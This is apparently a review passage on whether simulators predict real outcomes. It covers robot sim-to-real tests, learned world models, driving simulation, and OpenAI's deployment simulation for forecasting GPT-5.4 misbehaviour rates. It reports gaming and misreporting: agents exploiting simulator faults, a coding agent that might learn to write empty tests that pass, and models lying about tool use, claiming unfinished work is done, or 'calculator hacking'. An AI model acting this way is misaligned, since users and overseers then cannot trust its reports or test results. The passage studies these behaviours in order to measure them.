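In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine policies on a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a point in an unfamiliar room, given the distance and direction to it. The team set up cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each policy attempted five routes in each layout, three times each. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

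They then calculated the correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores, where 1 would be perfect. With the settings from an earlier research competition, the correlation for success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies were in the wrong order in simulation.

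One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. The policies were trained by trial and error in the simulator, and some learned to push into walls as a shortcut. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, even when that line cut through a wall, so the shortcut scored better than any route that didn't cut through walls. Agents often exploit flaws like this. Kadian and colleagues mention simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve ways of walking but instead grew tall and fell over, and hide-and-seek agents that used faulty physics to "surf" on top of obstacles.

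The team tested the simulator with sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Forecasts were best with sliding off and no movement error. Compared with the competition settings, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the path score, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five. The competition settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. The average gap between the simulated and real path scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

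The flaw also raised the scores of policies that had not learned to exploit it. Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on, yet eight scored higher in the flawed simulator than in reality. Sliding probably hid ordinary steering mistakes, because a robot that clipped a corner could keep moving.

Adding the movement error lowered the correlation and made forecasts worse, even though real robots do drift from their commands and the error model came from measurements of this kind of robot. Kadian and colleagues suspect that the model did not match the conditions in their room. Detail in the scanned surfaces was useful, since the correlation fell by 23% when they deleted 5% of the triangles that made up those surfaces.

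These figures probably make the repaired simulator look a little better than it is, because the team picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies that they then scored. The sample is also small. If we treat the nine policies as a random sample, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. But turning off sliding should help for an obvious physical reason, so the improvement is unlikely to be mostly luck.

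### Training in a simulator and forecasting from one

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) reported that "lower fidelity simulation" led to better results on real robots. They trained navigation policies for three four-legged robots in simulators with two levels of detail. The detailed version calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple version did not simulate walking. Once a second, it moved the robot's body to where the commanded speed would have taken it, unless something was in the way.

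The researchers then tested the policies on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot in an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of policy. Policies trained in the simple simulator reached the goal every time, while those trained in the detailed simulators did so in 40 to 67% of runs. Among policies trained in the same simulation software, Habitat, the one trained with detailed physics came too close to an obstacle about 41 times per run, compared with 3 times for the one trained without it.

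Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulator ran much faster, so its policies learned from about ten times as many steps. The policies trained with detailed physics had also adapted to their simulators' errors. For one robot, success fell from 50% to 22% when the team moved a policy from one detailed simulator to another. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason mattered, because no detailed-physics policy trained for as many steps as the simple simulator's policies.

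A simulator can be good for training a robot without being good for forecasting its performance. Training requires only that the resulting policy work in reality, even if its scores in the simulator are wrong, while forecasting requires that an existing policy score the same in the simulator as it will in reality. Truong and colleagues compared policies trained in different simulators, so their result shows which simulator produced better policies. To find out which one forecasts better, they would have had to run the same policies in both and compare the scores with real runs, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding turned on and off.

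The result suggests that a forecaster can leave out a process that something else handles reliably, but it doesn't show that a less detailed simulator forecasts better. Spot's built-in controller handles walking, so a navigation policy only has to choose a speed and direction. Truong and colleagues limit their claim to tasks of this kind and say that dexterous handling of objects needs detailed physics. They also calibrated the simple simulator by measuring the difference between Spot's commanded and actual speeds 6,000 times and adding matching random errors. New policies trained in the calibrated simulator still always succeeded and took more direct paths.

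The company with the coding agent might also need different simulations for training and forecasting. It might train the agent on thousands of toy repositories because they run quickly, but still need a copy of a real repository to forecast false test reports. The company should also check whether the agent was trained in sandboxes similar to the test sandbox. If the training sandbox counted an empty test file as a pass, the agent may have learned to write empty test files, and a test sandbox with the same fault wouldn't reveal the problem.

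### Repairing a simulator one part at a time

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, mostly avoided this problem because their policies had been trained on data from real robots and never in the simulator. The policies controlled robot arms that picked up a drink can, moved one object near another, or opened and closed drawers. The team wanted the better of two policies to also score higher in its simulated versions of these tasks, called SIMPLER, and didn't try to copy every property of the real scenes.

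Across these three kinds of task, simulated and real results had an average correlation of 0.92 for six policies on a Google robot, based on about 1,100 real attempts. On a second robot arm, three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality on all but one task.

Correlation has a weakness as a score for simulators, because it can change a lot through chance when the policies perform similarly. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how serious the ranking mistakes were:

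ranking error = (1/*N*) Σ_i max_j |*R*_i − *R*_j| × *w*_ij

Here *N* is the number of policies, *R*_i is the real success rate of policy *i*, and *w*_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 40%. If the simulator swaps the first two, the error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.07. If it swaps the last two, the error is 0.2, because choosing the wrong one would lower the real success rate by 30 percentage points instead of 10.

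Li and colleagues corrected two kinds of mismatch between the simulator and reality. The first was a control mismatch. Given the same commands, the simulated arm followed a different path from the real one and missed the can. The team replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints until the two paths matched. They then deliberately changed these settings to test how much the mismatch mattered. As the mismatch between the paths rose from 0.13 to 0.27 and then 0.43, the ranking error for picking up cans rose from 0.03 to 0.07 and then 0.10.

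The second mismatch was visual. The team pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, and recoloured the drawers and the robot arm to match photographs. They tested these repairs in different combinations on the drawer tasks with three policies:

| Visual repairs | Ranking error | Average gap between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Drawers and arm | 0.087 | 33 points |
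| Background | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Background and drawers | 0.142 | 25 points |
| Background, drawers and arm | 0.050 | 14 points |

Some partial repairs made things worse. This can happen when a simulation's errors offset each other, but Li and colleagues suspect instead that a scene that mixes realistic and artificial parts disrupts a policy more than a consistently artificial one does.

The evidence for this is thin, though. It covers only three policies, and the rise from 0.087 to 0.142 came from a single tie between two policies that both scored 44% in the simulator but opened real drawers 81% and 70% of the time. The gap in success rates shows the same pattern and is better evidence because it uses all the scores.

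Other details hardly affected the ranking. When the team varied the can's weight from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction eightfold, the ranking error for picking up cans stayed at 0.031, though the policies' success rates changed by up to 15%. A guess at the can's weight would therefore have been enough to rank the policies, but predicting their success rates would have required measuring it.

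Even with every repair, the simulator was better at ranking policies than at predicting their success rates. One policy picked up the can in 85% of real attempts and 86% of simulated ones. The simulator underestimated the success rates of the other five by 11 to 21 percentage points.

It also made one useful forecast about conditions nobody had yet tried. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and the policy RT-1-X was much less so. When the researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, while RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

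### Newer policies and scanned scenes

SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and written instructions as input. The tests covered nine tabletop tasks and included 1,115 attempts on a real robot. The researchers changed the lighting, layout, objects or wording of the instructions, and checked whether three simulators ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

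The robot and tasks differed from those in the original work, so newer policies may not be the only reason for SIMPLER's drop. The real rankings were also noisy, so even a perfect simulator would probably not have matched all of them. Each policy made at most 45 real attempts under each type of change, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 7 points.

The simulators that ranked the policies most accurately also tended to reproduce the causes of failure seen on the real robot. There, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance most. In one REALM task, the team replaced a banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a cucumber. This changed the policies' success rates but not their ranking, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about the weight of the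 can.

Newer simulators copy a particular place by scanning it. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a video a few minutes long into a simulated scene that a robot can act in. Building a scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. The scene is three-dimensional, unlike SIMPLER's pasted photograph, so it also works for the many newer policies that use a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

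Researchers compared four robot policies in six scenes, with 20 real attempts per policy in each scene. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.90, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. On LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulation benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90 and 95%, even though some performed well on the real robot and others performed poorly.

Before testing the policies, Jain and colleagues trained them briefly on about 350 demonstrations recorded in other simulated scenes. Without this training, the scans gave a correlation too low to rank the policies accurately. The team attributes this to small visual differences, such as missing shadows, that people would hardly notice. After the training, even scenes without textures gave fairly good correlations, although the most lifelike scenes gave the best.

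A little of this training helped more than a lot. In REALM, ten demonstrations per task raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. With twenty, the rankings were still reasonable, but the simulator was worse at showing which changes harm a policy than it had been with no training. Jain and colleagues also found that training for too long reduced the correlation.

This method would be hard to borrow for safety tests of language-model agents. It changes the policy to suit the simulator, so the tested policy is not quite the one people will use. That may be acceptable when measuring how well a robot stacks cubes. But if the company trained its coding agent on sandbox sessions before testing it, the training could change how often the agent makes false reports, which is what the company wants to measure.

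| Study | Policies | Real runs | Correlation | Were the success rates right too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 | 405 | 0.18, then 0.84 | Path scores were close after the repair |
| Li and colleagues | 6 | about 1,100 | 0.92 | Often 10 to 20 points too low |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 480 | 0.90 | They judged relative performance only |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | 1,115 | 0.40 to 0.70 (ranks) | It judged relative performance only |

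A correlation of 0.9 among four policies is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one that high would occur by chance about one time in twenty if simulated and real scores were unrelated. Jain and colleagues' result is stronger than a single correlation of this kind because it held in six scenes, though all six used the same four policies.

Other groups report similar figures. *WorldComposer* (2026) tested four policies on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.91. Its simulated success rates were also close to the real ones, so it came closer than most to predicting rates as well as rankings. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests, and found a correlation of 0.96. The correlations for opening and closing things were positive but less certain, with fewer real trials. All these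 tasks mainly involve rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends scanned scenes to soft objects and also reports a strong correlation with real trials.

### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a neural network, trained on videos of robots, that predicts the next images from the current one and the robot's commanded movement, without hand-written physics. The policy reacts to the predicted images, and the world model predicts what follows. A person or another AI model then watches the resulting video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

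Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early version of the world model ranked the policies correctly. It reproduced the robot arm's movements well but was less accurate with objects the arm touched. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that predicted success rates across the field don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies.

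The errors tend to be optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), which compared three policies using 45 real runs, both of the world models tested made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes one reason. When a gripper misses an object, a world model may show it picking the object up anyway. The straight line that the paper fitted to the results of existing world models was

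predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that truly succeeds 90% of the time would get a forecast of 91%, but one that succeeds 5% of the time would get 13%, more than twice the true rate. Such overestimates at low rates matter for AI agents because the behaviours that worry developers are usually rare. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 13 to 7 points. However, the "true" rates came from a conventional simulator, so this comparison doesn't show how well either model predicts a real robot.

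Simulated video that looks better does not always forecast better. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained about 324,000 short simulated segments into longer episodes and compared these with real robot runs. People scored each episode from 0 to 3 for how well it matched the real run. Two common measures of visual stability had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42 with this score. A frozen video does very well on both measures because nothing in it flickers, even though it shows nothing the robot does. Extra training data from other robots made objects look more consistent from frame to frame, but made the arm follow its commanded path less accurately.

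Ma and colleagues conclude that a good evaluator needs to follow the robot's actions faithfully over long periods more than it needs short-term visual realism. But in their results, measures of visual fidelity correlated more strongly with the human score than any other group of measures, at 0.78. Some of that correlation comes from how the score is defined, since an episode earns two points for the right outcome and one more for looking right. A score based only on outcomes would be a fairer test of whether appearance matters.

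Mistakes also build up over time, because each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next. Ma and colleagues tested several world models over 40 seconds and found that some began plausibly but then failed to keep the camera angle or the objects' identities consistent. Giving one model a memory that always included the first image improved its videos throughout.

Saving computing time can also change how world models rank policies. These models usually produce each image by refining random noise in several steps, and using fewer steps takes less computing time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three policies on 17 tasks. With only two steps, world models trained just to reconstruct images reversed the real order of two policies. Those also trained to make their internal representations predictable over time kept all three in the correct order.

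It's too early to rely on these models for unfamiliar policies and scenes. When Jain and colleagues tried a publicly available world model on their own scenes, it often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object, and it clearly misranked the policies, with a ranking error of 0.22. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), another survey, warns that a world model which ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank a new one that reaches unusual situations or exploits a fault in the model. Such a fault would repeat the sliding problem but be harder to find, because a neural network has no collision setting that a developer can inspect and turn off. Software agents face a similar risk when a language model simulates their tools.

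### Automated driving

Developers of automated vehicles rely heavily on simulation because road tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But in a survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses expressed concern that simulators may not fully capture real conditions, such as sensor noise and changes in light.

Many also worried about the difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the driving system plans a route through recorded traffic, but its choices don't change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test they do, so a small steering error can grow. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores for eight driving systems on one benchmark of each kind. The rank correlation was 0.90, but some systems clearly changed rank. Very cautious systems did well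 in the open-loop test but badly in the closed-loop one, where they lost points for driving slowly and running out of time. Closed-loop success correlated much more strongly with open-loop progress (0.83) than with open-loop collision avoidance (0.45). Neither benchmark involved a real car, so these figures measure only how well one computer test predicts another.

Closed-loop tests create a further difficulty because the controller reacts to the simulated car's motion. If the simulated car grips the road better than the real one, the controller gets different feedback and steers differently. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that nobody had measured how much such differences affect tests of the software that steers and brakes. It compares common simplifications with a detailed vehicle model and with data from a real car.

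*Sim2Val* (2025) compared real and simulated drives, using events such as junctions, bends and stops from road tests of a single driving system. For each event, the simulation replayed two seconds of the recording, and the system then drove in simulation for eight more. The paper reports a high correlation between the real and simulated drives on measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how far it was from the nearest other road user. Unlike the correlations for robots above, this one is calculated across many events for one system rather than across several systems, so it can't establish whether simulation would correctly show which of two systems is better.

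The researchers used the simulator to make road results more precise, rather than to replace them. Suppose a company has driven 100 events on the road, simulated the same 100, and simulated 10,000 others. If the 100 turn out easier in simulation than the 10,000, they were probably easier than usual on the road as well, and the company can correct for that:

estimate = *F̄* − *b* × (*Ḡ*₁₀₀ − *Ḡ*₁₀,₀₀₀)

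*F̄* is the average result on the road, the two *Ḡ* terms are the average simulated results for the 100 road events and for the 10,000 simulated ones, and *b* is how much the road result tends to change when the simulated result changes by one unit. If the simulator makes every result too good by the same amount, subtracting one *Ḡ* from the other removes that error. So this method can estimate an absolute rate even with a biased simulator, provided that the 100 road events and the 10,000 simulated ones come from the same mix of situations.

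The gain depends on how strongly simulated and real results correlate across events. If their correlation is ρ and simulated runs are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ². The 100 road events would then give an estimate as precise as about 526 road events without simulation if the correlation were 0.9, but only about 133 if it were 0.5.

The company with the coding agent could do the same if it first released the new version to a small share of its users and reran some of their sessions in the sandbox. This would probably help most with common outcomes, such as whether the agent finishes a task. It would probably help little with something as rare as 10 false reports per 100,000 turns, because an agent that makes a rare mistake in a real session will seldom repeat it in the rerun.

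## Forecasts of language-model behaviour checked after release

OpenAI's deployment simulation has an unreleased model respond to what users wrote in past ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, and later counted how often it did. The forecasts were more accurate than those from OpenAI's existing safety tests, but on average no more accurate than assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same.

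### How deployment simulation works

Call the new model X and the model already in use Y. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the conversation prefix.
2. X writes the next response, in software that resembles ChatGPT's.
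3. An automated audit searches X's responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the AI graders that count each one. The rates the graders find are the forecasts.
5. After the release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real conversations with X.

We write *r*(X → Y) for the rate of a behaviour when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, and *r*(X) for X's rate in real use. *r*(X → Y) is the forecast of *r*(X).

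Much of the realism here requires no extra work. Each prefix contains a real user's request, so nobody has to guess how patient a simulated user should be, and random sampling reproduces the mix of requests. The researchers still have to imitate the software around the model, including tools such as web search. The simulation also stops after one response, and any earlier responses in the prefix come from Y rather than X.

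The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, from 12 to 26 March 2026, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results therefore apply to ordinary chat, which may include web searches but is rarely like a long coding session.

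For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work the model has not done. The second example is similar to the false test reports in the coding example. An earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading for every category.

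### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, filing their forecasts and scoring rules before looking at the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed a second set, which they use in their main analysis. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

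They call the second set "outcome-blinded". The results could not have influenced these forecasts, but the forecasts were made after OpenAI had decided to release the model. The company's blog post describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts only as "pre-registered", so readers could easily assume that all of them came before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Predicting the direction of change

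The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used before releases. It consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 changes to predict across three releases.

The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). A forum version of the announcement by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release.

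Part of the difference comes from the extremism category. Challenging Prompts never got these models to produce extremist content, so it predicted no change in extremism for any release, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. A test that never triggers a behaviour has a real weakness, but the ten remaining cases are too few to show much about the other categories.

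For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both close to chance. Across all the tracked categories, including the deception categories that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

### Predicting rates

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

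The high correlation is weak evidence that the simulation forecasts well, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 87 times as often as it encouraged self-harm or handled it unsafely, and any forecast that ranked common behaviours above rare ones would correlate well with the observed rates. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would not change. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

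Some of the individual forecasts were very good and others were poor. The rates below are per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
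| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's most successful forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. For fabricated facts, the simulation's forecast was much less accurate than a forecast of no change would have been.

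To compare the two methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate *p* against the *K* incidents that the graders found in *N* real turns:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

The loss is smaller when the forecast gives the real count a higher probability. The simulation had a smaller loss than the "no change" baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly larger. The researchers then recalculated the average difference for each of the roughly one million ways to swap the two methods' scores within categories. In 66% of them, the simulation did at least as well as it did in the actual results (*p* = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation beats the baseline overall.

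It also doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Being wrong by a given factor adds about 100 times as much to the loss for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 turns as for one that occurs 3 times, so a few common behaviours determine the result. The simulation would have had the smaller average loss if fabricated facts had been excluded, and would have been much further behind if lying about tools had been excluded.

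The comparison is also sensitive to an error in a single number. Because of a typing error, the registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

The simulation had a smaller loss than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had to correct the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Challenging Prompts was also an easier baseline to beat. It doesn't measure real rates, so the researchers converted its scores into rates by fitting a line through three earlier models for each category. The line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for help with non-violent wrongdoing, but the real rate was 11.4.

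### Did the more realistic version forecast better?

The two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts are nearly a direct test of added realism, because the researchers scored both on the same outcomes. In the registered analysis, which still contained the typing error, the first set had a higher average loss than the baseline and the second had a lower one. The improvement from the first set to the second was about four times the gap that remained between the second set and the baseline after the correction.

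This suggests that making the software more like ChatGPT's improved the forecasts. But the evidence comes from one release, and Williams and colleagues do not say how much each change to the software contributed.

The improvement may not have extended to every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, contained an early forecast of about 47 harassing responses per 100,000. The later forecast, from the more realistic simulation, was 36.5, and the real rate was 63.4. If the graders were the same, the more realistic simulation predicted harassment less accurately.

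### Behaviours that changed and behaviours that did not

The simulation's forecasts improved on the old rates more often in categories where the rate changed more. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. This was true in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less.

Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a persistent bias in the simulation. The old rate is wrong only by the amount that behaviour has changed, while the simulation can detect the change but adds its own error. If the real rate changes by a factor of *c* and the simulation is wrong by a factor of *e*, the simulation is closer whenever *c* is larger than *e*. A typical *e* is 1.5, so the old rate is usually closer for behaviours that barely change.

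Before a release, a developer can see where the forecast differs from the old rate but cannot know which behaviours have changed. In the GPT-5.4 study, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The forecast was closer to the rate observed after release in four of them, and the old rate was closer in the other four. An alarming forecast is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the developer should not simply accept the number.

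The simulation's advantage also varied between releases. The table covers the nine harmful-content categories, and the typical error is the geometric mean of the multiplicative errors, calculated from the published rates.

| New model | Directions right, simulation | Directions right, Challenging Prompts | Typical error, simulation | Typical error, "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1.4× | 2.4× |
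| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 1.5× | 1.6× |

The simulation's forecasts were far better than assuming no change for GPT-5.1 but worse for GPT-5.2, so the conclusion from checking only one of these models would have depended on which one it was.

These results also test the calibration used in the earlier coding example, which multiplied the old real rate by the ratio between the two models' simulated rates. Over the 27 cases, calibration makes almost no difference, and the typical error is about 1.6 with or without it. If we leave out extremism, where some of the ratios depend on only one or two incidents, calibration reduces the typical error from 1.6 to 1.5. It seems to help a little when the counts are large enough.

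### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated software differs from the real software, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then ran it in the simulator on prefixes from its own conversations. They could then split the forecast's error into two factors:

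*r*(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ *r*(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the prefix error. Both runs use the same model and simulator, so only the conversations can explain a difference. The second factor is the environment error. The model and the kind of conversation are the same, but one rate comes from the simulator and the other from ChatGPT.

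For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated responses with different software than ChatGPT uses, and they have since corrected this. Web searches and other tools that depend on changing outside information are harder to reproduce.

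The factor of 21 came from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2. A company relying on this forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. The prefixes can account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least 8. The behaviour depends on the browser tool, so a difference in how the simulator handled the tool could plausibly have suppressed it.

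The environment was not always the main problem. Williams and colleagues' table of directions includes simulated rates for each old model, apparently from its own conversations, so it allows a similar comparison for GPT-5.2:

| Behaviour | Forecast from GPT-5.1's conversations | Simulated on GPT-5.2's own conversations | GPT-5.2, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
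| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |

For violent wrongdoing and sexual content, the simulator came close to the real rate when given the right conversations. In all nine harmful-content categories, the environment error for GPT-5.2 was a factor of 1.5 or less, while the forecasts were off by factors of up to 4. If both simulations used the same software, the change in conversations was the larger source of error for this release.

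For hate, two errors partly cancelled out. Using GPT-5.1's conversations inflated the forecast by a factor of 1.9, while the simulator lowered it by about 20%, leaving it 1.6 times too high. A perfect simulator run on the same conversations would have left it 1.9 times too high.

Newer conversations might reduce the prefix error. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover a wide range of uses. They now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice, because they later found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI also changed its models' instructions during those deployments.

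### Simulating more turns

The simulation covers only one response, so it misses anything that develops as the user and the new model react to each other. Simulating the user's reply, the model's next response and so on would be more realistic, but Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. This is weak evidence because they give no figures, but it is consistent with the theory. The prefixes already contain real earlier turns, whereas each extra turn requires a guess about what the user would say next. Simulating more turns would also not correct a fault in the browser tool.

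The finding may not carry over to coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. An early mistake affects everything that follows, and a simulation that stopped after a few calls would miss those effects. In the study's coding experiment, a language model supplied the tool responses so that the agent could finish its turn.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

The same simulation method that failed to forecast calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 could have discovered it in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's deployment and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. The result is retrospective and concerns one fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about, but it fits the earlier distinction between finding failures and forecasting their rates.

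For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about one in 35,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 real conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real conversations found nothing new. But the calculation assumes that the audit can detect anything that appears at least ten times, and calculator hacking is the only example that tests this assumption.

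### WildChat as a test of representativeness

Williams and colleagues also repeated the simulation with prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. These conversations are as real as OpenAI's recent ones, but they are older and come from a different group of users. The new models and the categories were the same as before, so the comparison mainly tests how much it matters that the conversations are representative.

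The forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with outdated conversations from WildChat. The WildChat forecasts were still useful, as they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Some of the paper's figures differ from those of Williams and colleagues because it covers two more models.

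Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories they consider most relevant to agents as in the others. These six include lying about tools, claiming unfinished work is done, and calculator hacking. The difference is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight categories of misalignment, which include these six. They probably treated very rare behaviours differently in the two averages, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

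The gap probably exists because WildChat contains few conversations in which agents could misbehave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with many tools are much rarer than in Codex, so WildChat would probably predict a coding agent's behaviour even less well.

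GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes at close to the real-world rate, even though nothing like it appeared in the original conversations. Prefixes from old conversations can therefore reveal a new behaviour if ordinary questions trigger it.

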